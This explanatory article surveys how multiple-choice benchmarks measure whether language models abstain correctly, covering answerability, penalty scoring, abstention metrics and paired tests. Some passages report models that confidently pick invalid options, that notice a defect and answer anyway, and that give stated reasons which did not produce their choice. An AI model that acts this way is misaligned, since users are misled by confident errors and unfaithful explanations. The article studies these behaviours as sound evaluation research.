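# Measuring correct abstention in multiple-choice tests of language models: answer accuracy and justification accuracy

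## What makes abstaining on a multiple-choice question correct

Researchers use multiple-choice tests to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a simple program can grade thousands of responses by matching letters. Most questions have one right answer in the list. Some tests also include questions on which the model should abstain, which means picking none of the ordinary answers, for example because the question leaves out a necessary fact or the right answer isn't in the list.

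Abstention is also needed outside exams. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give her but doesn't mention the dog's weight, so any definite dose would rest on an invented weight.

It is easier to record that a model abstained than to find out whether it had a good reason. The usual score, answer accuracy, is the share of questions on which the chosen response matches the one marked correct, so it does not measure the model's reasons. Justification accuracy is the share of a specified set of questions on which the model's stated reason is the right one. Defining a correct abstention first helps explain how the two scores can differ.

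### The parts of an item

Test designers call a question together with its answers an item. Here is one:

> A train leaves at 9:00 and travels 120 km. When does it arrive?
>
> A. 10:00  B. 10:30  C. 11:00  D. 12:00  E. Cannot be determined

The question gives no speed. Arriving at 10:00 would require 120 km/h, 10:30 would require 80, 11:00 would require 60 and 12:00 would require 40. These are all ordinary speeds for a train, so nothing in the item favours one time over another. The key, which is the response the test marks as correct, is E, "Cannot be determined". The four times are the substantive options, and a wrong substantive option is a distractor. "Cannot be determined" is an abstention option, a listed option for declining to answer. Other common abstention options are "None of the above" and "I don't know".

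This speed-missing item has two useful variants. The speed-stated item adds that the train travels at 60 km/h, so the journey takes two hours, the key becomes 11:00, and "cannot be determined" is wrong. The answer-deleted item keeps the speed but removes 11:00, leaving three times that are all wrong. An item is answerable if its substantive options include a valid answer, given the information supplied, and unanswerable otherwise. Only the speed-stated item is answerable, so a model that picks a time on either of the other two makes an invalid choice.

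Deleting the right answer works here because arithmetic makes each time offered plainly right or wrong. Many exam questions don't have such clear-cut options. NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021), for people who write medical exams in the United States, recommends items that ask for the single best answer, where the distractors can be partly right. Its sample item lists five somewhat likely diagnoses and asks for the most likely. Deleting that diagnosis would make the second most likely one a defensible choice and leave "none of the above" debatable as the correct answer. For this reason, *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns against "none of the above" wherever the options are not absolutely true or false.

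### Three grounds for abstaining

In an answer-deleted item, abstaining is correct because none of the listed options is valid, though the question itself is sound. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) builds a test of Arctic science from such items by replacing the right answer with another distractor. Anyone with the source paper could still answer the question. Such items are hard for models. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* that the performance of 28 models dropped by 30–50% when "none of the above" was the correct option on questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions.

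Abstaining is also correct when the question is defective. The question may lack a necessary fact, as in the item that omits the speed, or it may contain a false premise (the operator had cancelled the train), a contradiction (one sentence puts the speed at 60 km/h and the next at 80), or an ambiguity (two trains leave at 9:00 and the question does not identify which one it means). AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues assembled from 20 datasets, also includes questions that depend on personal opinion and questions whose answers may have changed since the model was trained.

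Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, define a question q as answerable in a context c if the set of answers that the context supports, F(c, q), has exactly one member, |F(c, q)| = 1. A missing speed makes the set large, and a contradiction can make it empty. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also classes questions as unanswerable if they have no valid answer or several equally defensible ones. If O is the set of substantive options, then for the speed-stated item F = {11:00}, and 11:00 belongs to O. For the answer-deleted item F is still {11:00}, but 11:00 no longer belongs to O. By Gu and colleagues' definition, the question in the answer-deleted item is therefore answerable, even though the item is not, because the fault is in the list of options.

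The remaining reason to abstain is that the model does not know which option is correct, even though the question is sound and the right answer is listed. A model that cannot divide 120 by 60 is in this position on the version of the item that states the speed.

An invalid option list and a defective question are both facts about the item, and they hold for every model that takes the test. Ignorance is a fact about one model. The notation in Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, reflects this. They write answerability as a(x), a function of the query x alone, and confidence as c(x, y), which depends also on the response y that the model produces. (Their survey adds a further ground, human values, for requests that a model should refuse as harmful or too personal. It has little bearing on train times.)

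One key therefore cannot cover all three grounds. Suppose one model solves the speed-stated item, and another would pick 10:30. Only the second has good reason to abstain, but the key is 11:00 for both. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* by fixing only part of their key in advance. Their test lets a model answer, abstain because the question is defective ("Data Uncertain") or abstain because of its own limits ("Model Uncertain"). They label the defective questions beforehand, but "Model Uncertain" is correct for any answerable question that the tested model fails to solve, so each model has its own set of these questions.

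A model's skill at recognising defects in questions is a poor guide to its skill at recognising its own limits. Ren and colleagues score each with an F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model labels more of the relevant questions and fewer of the others. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognising defects and 29.0 for recognising its own limits. On reasoning questions, the version of Qwen3-235B that writes out long reasoning scored 0.0 for recognising its own limits, against 84.8 for the version that does not, although it answered slightly more accurately (80.0% against 78.9%).

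Some studies judge abstention solely by the model's own ability. The "Abstain Accuracy" measure in *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) credits a model for abstaining whenever it would otherwise have answered wrongly. A model that would pick 10:30 on the speed-stated item is therefore right to abstain by this measure, but wrong by a fixed key. Both verdicts are valid because the standards measure different things, so a reader who sees a figure for "correct abstention" needs to check which standard it uses.

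### Abstaining as an answer and as a withdrawal

Choosing a keyed "cannot be determined" option is an answer, because it makes a claim about the item that can be false, as it is when the item states the speed. *Composition Collapse* (2026), a study of how models combine facts, counts the reply INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE as a valid answer rather than a blank. It grades the reply as right only where the answer is unknowable from the model's training data, as with invented entities, and as wrong for real facts that predate the end of training.

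An "I don't know" option that is never the keyed answer, by contrast, makes no claim about the train and lets the model skip the question. Under plain scoring it earns nothing, so a model loses nothing by guessing instead, unless the test penalises wrong answers. Exams for people have long used the option in this way. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, on questionnaires about autism, explains that the option is meant to reduce random guessing but also hides partial knowledge. For example, someone who sees that 120 km at 60 km/h must take longer than an hour can rule out 10:00, but a "don't know" answer doesn't record that.

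The wording of the abstention option affects whether choosing it is correct. On the answer-deleted item, "none of the above" is true, while "cannot be determined" is strictly false because the question gives enough information to work out that the train arrives at 11:00. On the speed-missing item, "cannot be determined" is true. "None of the above" would assert that the train does not arrive at any of the four listed times, but the question doesn't rule out that it could arrive at 10:30.

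Some tests do not distinguish between not knowing the answer and recognizing that no option is correct. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,900 items, each with a single merged option, "I Don't Know/None of the Above". Half the items are unanswerable because a plausible wrong option replaces the right one, and on those the merged option is scored as correct. About 900 of the items concern Carnatic music, the classical tradition of southern India, chosen because training data contain little about it. A model that has no knowledge of the scale in question could honestly choose the merged option on every such item. It would be marked correct on the unanswerable half, just like a model that knew the right scale and saw that it was missing, and wrong on the answerable half.

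Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, instruct models to reply "I don't know" when a mathematics problem lacks information or has no solution. For those problems, "I don't know" is the correct answer. Whether a response counts as an answer or an abstention therefore depends on the answer key and the instructions, not just on its wording.

A test can let a model abstain without listing abstention as an option. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), the model writes ABSTAIN in place of a letter. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) compares a listed "none" option with an instruction that merely permits "none", using items with the right answer removed. Under the instruction, eleven models made invalid choices at rates from 0.120 to 0.975. Each model's rate fell between its rate with a listed option and its rate in another format that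 pools answers, so how often a model abstains depends partly on how the test offers abstention.

Free-text replies are also harder to grade because a model can hedge, as in "The speed is missing, but at 60 km/h it would arrive at 11:00." Wen and colleagues call a mixture of declining and answering "partial abstention". Kirichenko and colleagues count replies that communicate uncertainty or caveats as abstention, which could include this reply. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test of questions about a robot's surroundings, does not count best guesses or answers with a disclaimer as abstention. A multiple-choice item avoids this dispute by requiring one letter, but it also rules out some sensible replies. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models to respond to a missing premise by asking for it, giving a conditional answer, or abstaining, and the multiple-choice question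 about the train allows only abstention.

### Right choices and right reasons

Suppose three models pick "cannot be determined" on the train question that omits the speed. The first model's justification is that the question gives no speed. The second model's justification is that trains are often late. The third model picked a letter at random, which gives the correct answer one time in five.

All three abstentions are warranted, because there is a good reason to abstain, whether or not the model identified it. A warranted abstention is principled if the model abstained for that reason, so only the abstention that cited the missing speed might be principled. The remark about late trains is no better than a pretext, because it would apply equally to the item that states the speed, where abstaining is wrong. The blind pick is a lucky abstention, meaning that it matches the key but came from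 a guess or a general habit of abstaining.

Crossing the choice with the reason gives four combinations, here for the speed-missing item.

| | Right reason | Wrong reason, or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Right choice** | Picks "cannot be determined" because the question gives no speed | Picks "cannot be determined" because trains are often late, or blindly |
| **Wrong choice** | Notes that the speed is missing, assumes 60 km/h and picks 11:00 | Picks 11:00 because "120 km takes two hours", without noticing the gap |

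Answer accuracy is the sum of the top row. Joint accuracy is the top left cell alone, the share of items on which both the choice and the justification are right.

A system sometimes abstains correctly but for the wrong reason. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) describes a system that abstains on claims when the evidence is conflicting or insufficient. Among its correct abstentions, the system attributed 14.3% of the conflicting cases to insufficient evidence and 18.7% of the insufficient cases to conflicting evidence. These labels came from the system's numerical estimates rather than from reasons written by a model, so the figures show confusion between two related grounds for abstaining and do not measure bad explanations in general.

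A model can land in the same cell more easily on the answer-deleted item. If it miscalculates and gets 11:30, it will not find that time on the list either, and will correctly choose "none of the above". Teachers know this problem. A University of Waterloo presentation, *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing*, discusses whether students who correctly pick "none of the above" know the right answer, and suggests a bonus for those who write it in, which for the train would be 11:00.

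Models often identify the defect in a question and still pick an answer. Gu and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to check whether a model had recognised during its reasoning that information was missing. Even after they trained one Qwen3 model on such problems, it detected the gap in 77.8% of under-specified questions but abstained on only 63.6%. It therefore detected the gap and answered anyway on at least 14.2% of the questions, and the true share may be higher because it may have abstained on some questions without detecting the gap. Liu and colleagues interrupted models in the middle of problems that the models went on to fail, and asked them to explain why the question was unanswerable. Many of the explanations were correct, but this is weaker evidence of awareness because the request itself reveals that the question has no answer.

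Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that models that answer without noticing the missing information have answered a different question from the one posed. On the train item, the model would have answered the version that states the speed, using a speed it supplied itself.

A response that matches the key can fall short of principled abstention in two ways. First, the key may be wrong. If a passage above the train question gave the journey time as two hours, the arrival time would be 11:00, and a model that matched a key of "cannot be determined" would have made the same mistake as the test writer. Second, the key may be right, but the model may have chosen the option for a different reason from the one it gives. It may write that the speed is missing when it chose the option because of its position in the list or a habit of choosing cautious wording. The written reason is then correct, but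 it is not a faithful justification because it played no part in producing the choice.

There is some direct evidence that abstention can have causes other than the test item. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies separate but partly overlapping patterns of internal activity for abstention related to problems in the query, limits of knowledge and human values. Intervening on these patterns in the models' middle layers controlled whether the models abstained. The study covers only two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

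## How the choice to abstain is scored

Answer accuracy rewards a model for guessing when it does not know the answer. If the speed-stated item has only its four arrival times as options, and the model may also reply ABSTAIN for 0 points, a blind guess scores higher on average because it is right one time in four and so is worth 0.25 points. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the same two values for MMLU and for HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion.

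Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice on a test that scores responses as 1 or 0 and abstentions as 0. However uncertain the model is, at least one response has some chance of earning the point. They argue that such tests help to keep models hallucinating, or stating falsehoods with confidence, because a model that guesses when unsure ranks higher on leaderboards. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

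Plain accuracy also penalizes abstention on items that are unanswerable because of a mistake in the question. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions on average. If no listed option is valid, a model that abstains gets 0, while a model that picks the option wrongly marked correct gets 1.

When abstention is the keyed answer to some items, abstaining can earn points. Suppose a model gives its favourite substantive option a probability p of being right, and gives a probability q to the item having no valid option. If matching the key earns one point, the expected score is p for picking the substantive option and q for abstaining. A model that puts 30% on 11:00 and 40% on "none of the above" therefore does better by abstaining. A test that keys abstention on unanswerable questions also allows a perfect score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary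 of the paper, states that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions are unanswerable, which is true of tests that give abstention no credit. Even when abstention is keyed on some items, a model that can see that an item is sound but cannot solve it still does best by guessing.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A test can make guessing unprofitable by deducting points for errors. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's best option has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

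p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L.

The expected score from answering is above 0 only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To maximize its expected score, a model should answer when p is above that threshold and abstain when p is below it.

| Penalty L | Answer only if p exceeds | Average score of a blind guess among four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
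| 3 | 0.75 | −2 |

The penalty of 1/3 is the classical correction for guessing on four-option items. For k options the penalty is 1/(k − 1), which makes the average score of a blind guess exactly 0. A model can still gain by guessing if it can rule out an option. If it rules out 10:00 on the speed-stated item, it has a one-in-three chance of picking the right time from the remaining three. Its guess is worth 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/3) = 1/9 of a point on average, so it should still answer. Abstaining would be the better choice only if the penalty exceeded 1/2.

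Higher penalties can change how good a model looks. Ravikumar describes an index by Jackson and colleagues that fixes the penalty at 1. Only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so the other 33 did no better than a model that abstains on every question.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the scoring rule in the prompt. Under their suggested wording, the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Substituting L = t/(1 − t) into the threshold L/(1 + L) gives t, so the instruction and the scoring agree. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The proposal is based on human exams. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT among the exams that have used penalties or the equivalent,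 with the rule in the instructions.

They argue for stating the threshold on grounds of fairness as well as incentives. If a test hides its penalty, a model that abstains often does well when the penalty is severe, while one that answers more readily does well when it is mild. No single model is best in general unless it is always right. If the prompt gives the threshold, one model can adjust to each case. They also want the rule added to established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test does little to offset the many leaderboards that reward guessing.

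The 2026 version of the proposal uses a different scale, according to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Answering is then worth p and abstaining is worth t, which leads to the same decision. Both versions fit the scheme in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), which sets any three scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal on multiple-choice items. Writing these as s_cor, s_inc and s_ref, answering pays if

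p > (s_ref − s_inc) / (s_cor − s_inc).

The rule changes again if a test also gives a point for abstaining on unanswerable items. Abstaining then has an expected score of q, the probability that the item is unanswerable, and the threshold for answering rises to (q + L)/(1 + L). With a penalty of L = 1 and q = 0.4, the model would need p above 0.7 to answer. No substantive option can have a probability above 0.6, so the model should abstain.

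All of this assumes that the model estimates p sensibly. The item with the missing speed does not give enough information to justify any of the listed times, but a model that assumes 60 km/h without noticing may be almost certain of 11:00. A penalty gives that model no reason to abstain, because its confidence need not fall when a question is unanswerable. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* applies penalties to similar items, where no listed option is valid.

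### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested the response to penalties directly with a method called RiskEval. They told each of ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost a stated penalty and ABSTAIN earned 0, and also asked for a numerical confidence. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining ranged from about 0.09 to 0.99. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

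Abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, a model should have answered only when it was at least 91% confident. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, yet its decisions to answer or abstain matched this threshold on only 19% of items. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding, and to abstain if it was too low, made a negligible difference.

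Wang and colleagues then replaced each model's own decision to answer or abstain with one made by applying the threshold to its stated confidence. They divided scores by 1 + L to make them comparable across penalties. On the same hard questions and high penalties, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and the other nine models also improved. The researchers took this as evidence that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it.

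The improvement on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence for that reading. A model that abstains on everything scores 0, and all ten models stayed below 0 even with the threshold applied for them. With questions this hard and penalties this large, almost any rule that produced more abstentions would have helped. GPQA Diamond gives better support because, averaged over all the penalties, nine of the ten models already scored above 0 and applying the threshold still added between 0.020 and 0.157.

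A high match between decisions and stated confidence can also be misleading, because an overconfident model can achieve it. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the best match on the hard questions, at 62%, but its score was −0.775. Its stated confidence averaged 85%, far above its accuracy. A model that answered every question and always claimed certainty would match the threshold perfectly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions may also follow some internal estimate better than they follow its stated confidence.

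Moon reports that four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' own case study abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Moon also reports that the models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* refused more multiple-choice items as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would maximise their scores. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision by itself or split it into steps. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), by contrast, describes frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt.

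When models abstain more under a stated rule, the prompt's wording may be responsible rather than the rule itself. Moon tested the two separately on short factual questions, all answerable, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. This may be partly because abstention was already at 93% and had little room to rise. But in four other models that abstained on 38–66% of questions with the same line, abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

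Moon also checked whether decisions on individual questions were consistent. If a model follows the rule and its confidence stays fixed, it cannot decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, one version did this on 40% of questions. In a further test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the threshold as a strict cut-off and 0 means ignoring it. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they still abstained on their own answers only a few points more often as the threshold rose.

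Taking the decision to abstain away from the model can produce more orderly behaviour. Moon asked each model separately whether its answer was correct, used graded answers to convert the reply into a probability, and kept only the answers above a threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, while accuracy on them rose from 71% to 82% and 89%. The conversion used grades from the test questions themselves, which helps considerably. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the method did worse at 0.75 than abstaining every time.

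Training can also change whether a model abstains. *Honesty over Accuracy* gives models +1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and a penalty for errors during training, and different penalties produce different levels of caution. A model trained for one fixed penalty currently does better than a single model trained to adjust to many. Moon trained an OLMo 3 model to abstain according to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. When tested at a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised this to 93–94%. Because an instruction about length removed the model's caution, that caution is very unlikely to have depended on an assessment of each question.

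### Doubt that leans towards a wrong option

A threshold uses one number, the probability that the model's chosen answer is right. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that this ignores where the rest of the probability goes. Burns gives the example of two models facing an item whose right answer is C:

| | A | B | C | D | "I don't know" |
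|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| **Model 2** | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% |

Both models give C a probability of 40%, so both should abstain at a threshold of 0.5 and answer at a threshold of 0.25. But Model 1 puts most of its remaining probability on wrong answers, while Model 2 puts most of it on abstaining. Burns thinks Model 1 is more dangerous in use and that a score should reflect this.

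Burns's alternative multiplies the difference between the probability of the right option, p_c, and the total for the wrong ones, P_W, by one minus the probability of "I don't know":

score = (p_c − P_W) × (1 − p_IDK).

Model 1 scores −0.188 and Model 2 scores 0.116. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the formula simplifies to p_c² − P_W². The score therefore always rises when probability moves to "I don't know" from wrong options, and always falls when it moves there from the right option. Burns tested six fairly small models on 12 benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below 0. The best model reached only 0.19 on its strongest benchmark, against an answer accuracy of 67.8%.

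The objection holds for thresholds on a single raw probability, but it is weaker if the test first excludes the probability of abstaining. Among the substantive options, Model 1 then gives C a probability of 40/99, or about 40%, and Model 2 gives it 40/61, or about 66%, so a threshold of 50% separates the two models.

A general habit of abstaining can also improve Burns's score. If such a habit halved the probability Model 1 gave to every substantive option and moved the rest to "I don't know", the model's score would improve from −0.188 to −0.047, even though the model would know no more about the item. The score also gives no positive credit for abstaining on an unanswerable item. For such an item p_c is 0 and the formula becomes −P_W², so the best possible result is 0. Tests that include unanswerable items need to count the outcomes separately.

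### Counting abstentions on both kinds of item

Madhusudhan and colleagues call their test with the merged abstention option Abstain-QA. The analysis crosses the kind of item with the model's choice, in a table like this one, where the letters stand for numbers of items:

| | Picks a substantive option | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable item** | Right answer (a) or distractor (b) | False abstention (c) |
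| **Unanswerable item** | Invalid choice (d) | Correct abstention (e) |

The correct-abstention rate, H, is the share of unanswerable items on which the model abstains. The false-abstention rate, F, is the share of answerable items on which it abstains. Abstention precision is the share of all abstentions that fall on unanswerable items. Coverage is the share of all items on which the model picks an answer rather than abstaining, and accuracy on attempted items is the share of those answers that are correct.

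A model can score well on most of these measures by abstaining nearly always or hardly ever. The next table shows four hypothetical models on a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable items. The selective model gets 60 answerable items right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. It also abstains on 70 of the unanswerable items. Another model abstains on everything. The "nearly always" model answers only the five easiest answerable items, all correctly. The "hardly ever" model abstains on two items, both obviously defective, and gets 70 answerable items right.

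| Measure | Formula | Selective | Always abstains | Nearly always | Hardly ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | (a + e) / all items | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.36 |
| H | e / (d + e) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| F | c / (a + b + c) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Abstention precision | e / (c + e) | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Coverage | (a + b + d) / all items | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.025 | 0.99 |
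| Accuracy on attempted items | a / (a + b + d) | 0.55 | undefined | 1.00 | 0.35 |

Constant abstention gives a perfect H, and answering only a few easy items gives perfect accuracy on attempted items. The model that hardly ever abstains has the best F, the best abstention precision and the highest coverage, even though it makes an invalid choice on 98 of the 100 unanswerable items. A study that reports only one of these measures therefore gives little evidence of whether a model can tell answerable from unanswerable items. H and F together are much more informative, because a model with a fixed habit of abstaining cannot raise both.

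Answer accuracy depends heavily on u, the share of items that are unanswerable. If A is the share of answerable items the model gets right, answer accuracy equals (1 − u)A + uH. On Abstain-QA, u is one half, so a model that always chooses the merged option scores 50% without any knowledge of the subject. If 90% of the items were unanswerable, it would score 90%.

Abstention precision also depends on the proportion of unanswerable items. The selective model's precision is 0.78 when half the items are unanswerable. If only a tenth are unanswerable and the model's H stays at 0.70 and its F at 0.20, its precision falls to 0.28 because false abstentions outnumber correct ones. Changing the proportion does not by itself change H or F, so they are easier to compare between tests.

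Studies also define "accuracy on attempted items" differently. The selective model scores 75% if the denominator is its 80 picks on answerable items, and 55% if the denominator also includes its 30 invalid choices. Wang and colleagues define it as accuracy over all the questions a model answers. Their analysis has no separate class of unanswerable items, and Moon's questions are all answerable, so neither study gives an H. Both encourage a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Under a fixed key, these abstentions would count towards F, though many may be warranted.

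### Recognising an abstention in a free-text reply

AbstentionBench applies this kind of counting to questions with many types of defects. Ravikumar reports its finding that extra training to work through problems step by step reduced models' abstention by 24% on average, including in subjects that the training covered. The average comes from only two pairs of models, each comparing a reasoning model with one that lacked this training.

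Ravikumar's explanation is that models learn to commit to an answer because such training rewards right final answers and gives nothing for declining. A lower H would fit that explanation, but it would also fit a weaker ability to notice defects. The change in F helps to distinguish the two, because F should also fall if the model has only become less inclined to abstain, but can stay the same if the model has become worse at noticing defects.

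AbstentionBench accepts free-text replies, so an LLM judge decides whether each one is an abstention. The method used to identify abstentions can change the totals a great deal. In Moon's study, an LLM judge counted 20% of one reasoning model's replies as abstentions, while a simple rule that looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence counted 1%. The LLM judge agreed with human labels on 97.1% of a random sample of 240 replies, compared with 83.8% for the simple rule.

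Even when the judge in AbstentionBench accurately recognises abstention, it does not check the model's reason against a reference. For the item with the missing speed, "I can't tell, because the question gives no speed" and "I can't tell, because trains are often late" both count as correct abstentions.

The other scores have the same limitation, since they use only the model's choice, the key and sometimes a confidence figure or the probabilities of the options. For example, one model might abstain on train questions after working out that a necessary fact is missing, while another abstains whenever the text does not contain "km/h". If every unanswerable item in a test omits the speed and every answerable item states it in km/h, the two models would make identical choices. They would get the same H, F and penalised score, although only the first abstained for the right reason.

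## Testing the same question with and without a valid answer

H and F show whether a model abstains more often on unanswerable items than on answerable ones, but the two groups can differ in other ways. For example, only the answerable items might contain "km/h". A paired test reduces this problem by comparing two versions of the same question, one with a valid answer among its options and one without.

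Designers usually start from an answerable item, because an existing test already identifies the right option. They delete that option, or replace it with another distractor, and keep the rest, as with the speed-stated and answer-deleted train items. The model then sees the two versions separately, with permission to abstain on both. It gets credit only if it picks 11:00 on the first version and abstains on the second. (A designer can also pair the speed-missing item with the speed-stated one, but that comparison is more useful for testing whether a stated reason led to the choice.)

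*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024), which covers models that take images as well as text, introduces the term "dual accuracy" for the share of pairs in which a model answers the first version correctly and abstains on the second. A model that always answers or always abstains scores 0, because it fails one version of every pair. A model also fails the pair if it abstains on the answer-deleted item only because it miscalculated the time as 11:30, since it won't pick 11:00 on the item that states the speed.

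To calculate dual accuracy, a study has to match the results for the two versions item by item, because the averages alone are not enough. A model that answers 80% of the first versions correctly and abstains on 70% of the second could succeed on anything from 50% to 70% of the pairs. A model that abstains at random will also pass some pairs, so dual accuracy still needs a correction for chance.

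### Early tests without an abstention option

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison in *Wait, that's not an option* (2024). They gave models questions with two wrong options and no abstention option, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. As a control, they also asked each question with one right and one wrong option.

The prompt told the model to respond only with A or B. In the easy condition it also warned that the answer might not be listed, and in the hard condition it told the model to pick an option even if both were wrong. The standard condition added neither line. A response succeeded if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the right answer anyway. These are some of the results on addition, in percent:

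| Model | Easy | Standard | Hard | Accuracy with one right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3 | 64.5 | 57.3 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 100 | 42.5 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base version | 100 | 99 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, trained on human feedback | 53 | 16 | 16 | 89.1 |

The models could do the sums, so ignorance cannot explain most of these failures. Góral and colleagues argue that training models to be helpful can make them put following instructions ahead of judgement. Qwen2-Math-7B fits this explanation, since its base version, which had no such training, did far better than the trained version. DeepSeekMath-7B fits it less well. The version trained on human feedback scored 100% in all three conditions, while the version trained only on instructions scored between 12% and 42.5%.

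The instruction to respond only with A or B makes failures hard to interpret, because a model that picks 1 for 0 + 0 may be following the instruction even though it can detect that both options are wrong. Scores rose when the researchers removed the instruction, and also when models could reason step by step. Successes are ambiguous too, because a base model that writes "0" instead of A or B gets credit even if it didn't check whether the options were valid.

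Later models still make many invalid choices when the prompt lets them abstain. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* reuses the 400 MMLU questions from Góral and colleagues' study, but deletes the right option and allows ABSTAIN. On the 340 questions that remained after a check for faulty items, GPT-5-mini abstained 53.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B 59.7%. Even on questions they had answered correctly in all three runs, GPT-5-mini made invalid choices 42.2% of the time and Qwen3-8B 32.7%.

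### Mathematics items with the right option deleted

The main experiment in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* uses 1,118 mathematics items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with ten options each. The researchers first had each model answer the items with all the options present, in three runs. They then deleted the right option and ran the items three more times, with ABSTAIN as an allowed reply. In the second prompt, they offered 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for ABSTAIN, and told the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct. Models wrote out their reasoning in both versions.

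A model that could not solve the original item has no basis for detecting that the correct answer has been removed. The study therefore also reports invalid choices on "stably solved" items, those the model answered correctly in all three original runs. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, answer listed | Abstention, answer deleted | Invalid choices on stably solved items | Stably solved, then abstained |
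|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 88.4 | 10.2 | 87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 85.6 | 12.8 | 83 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1 | 81.1 | 15.5 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 69.0 | 27.6 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 35 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2 | 90.1 | 9.1 | 83 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.5 | 83.8 | 13.6 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 79.3 | 19.4 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 89.0 | 8.6 | 69 |

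The last column is an estimate, not a figure from the study. It is the share of items that a model solved stably multiplied by the model's abstention rate on those items, so it is close to dual accuracy.

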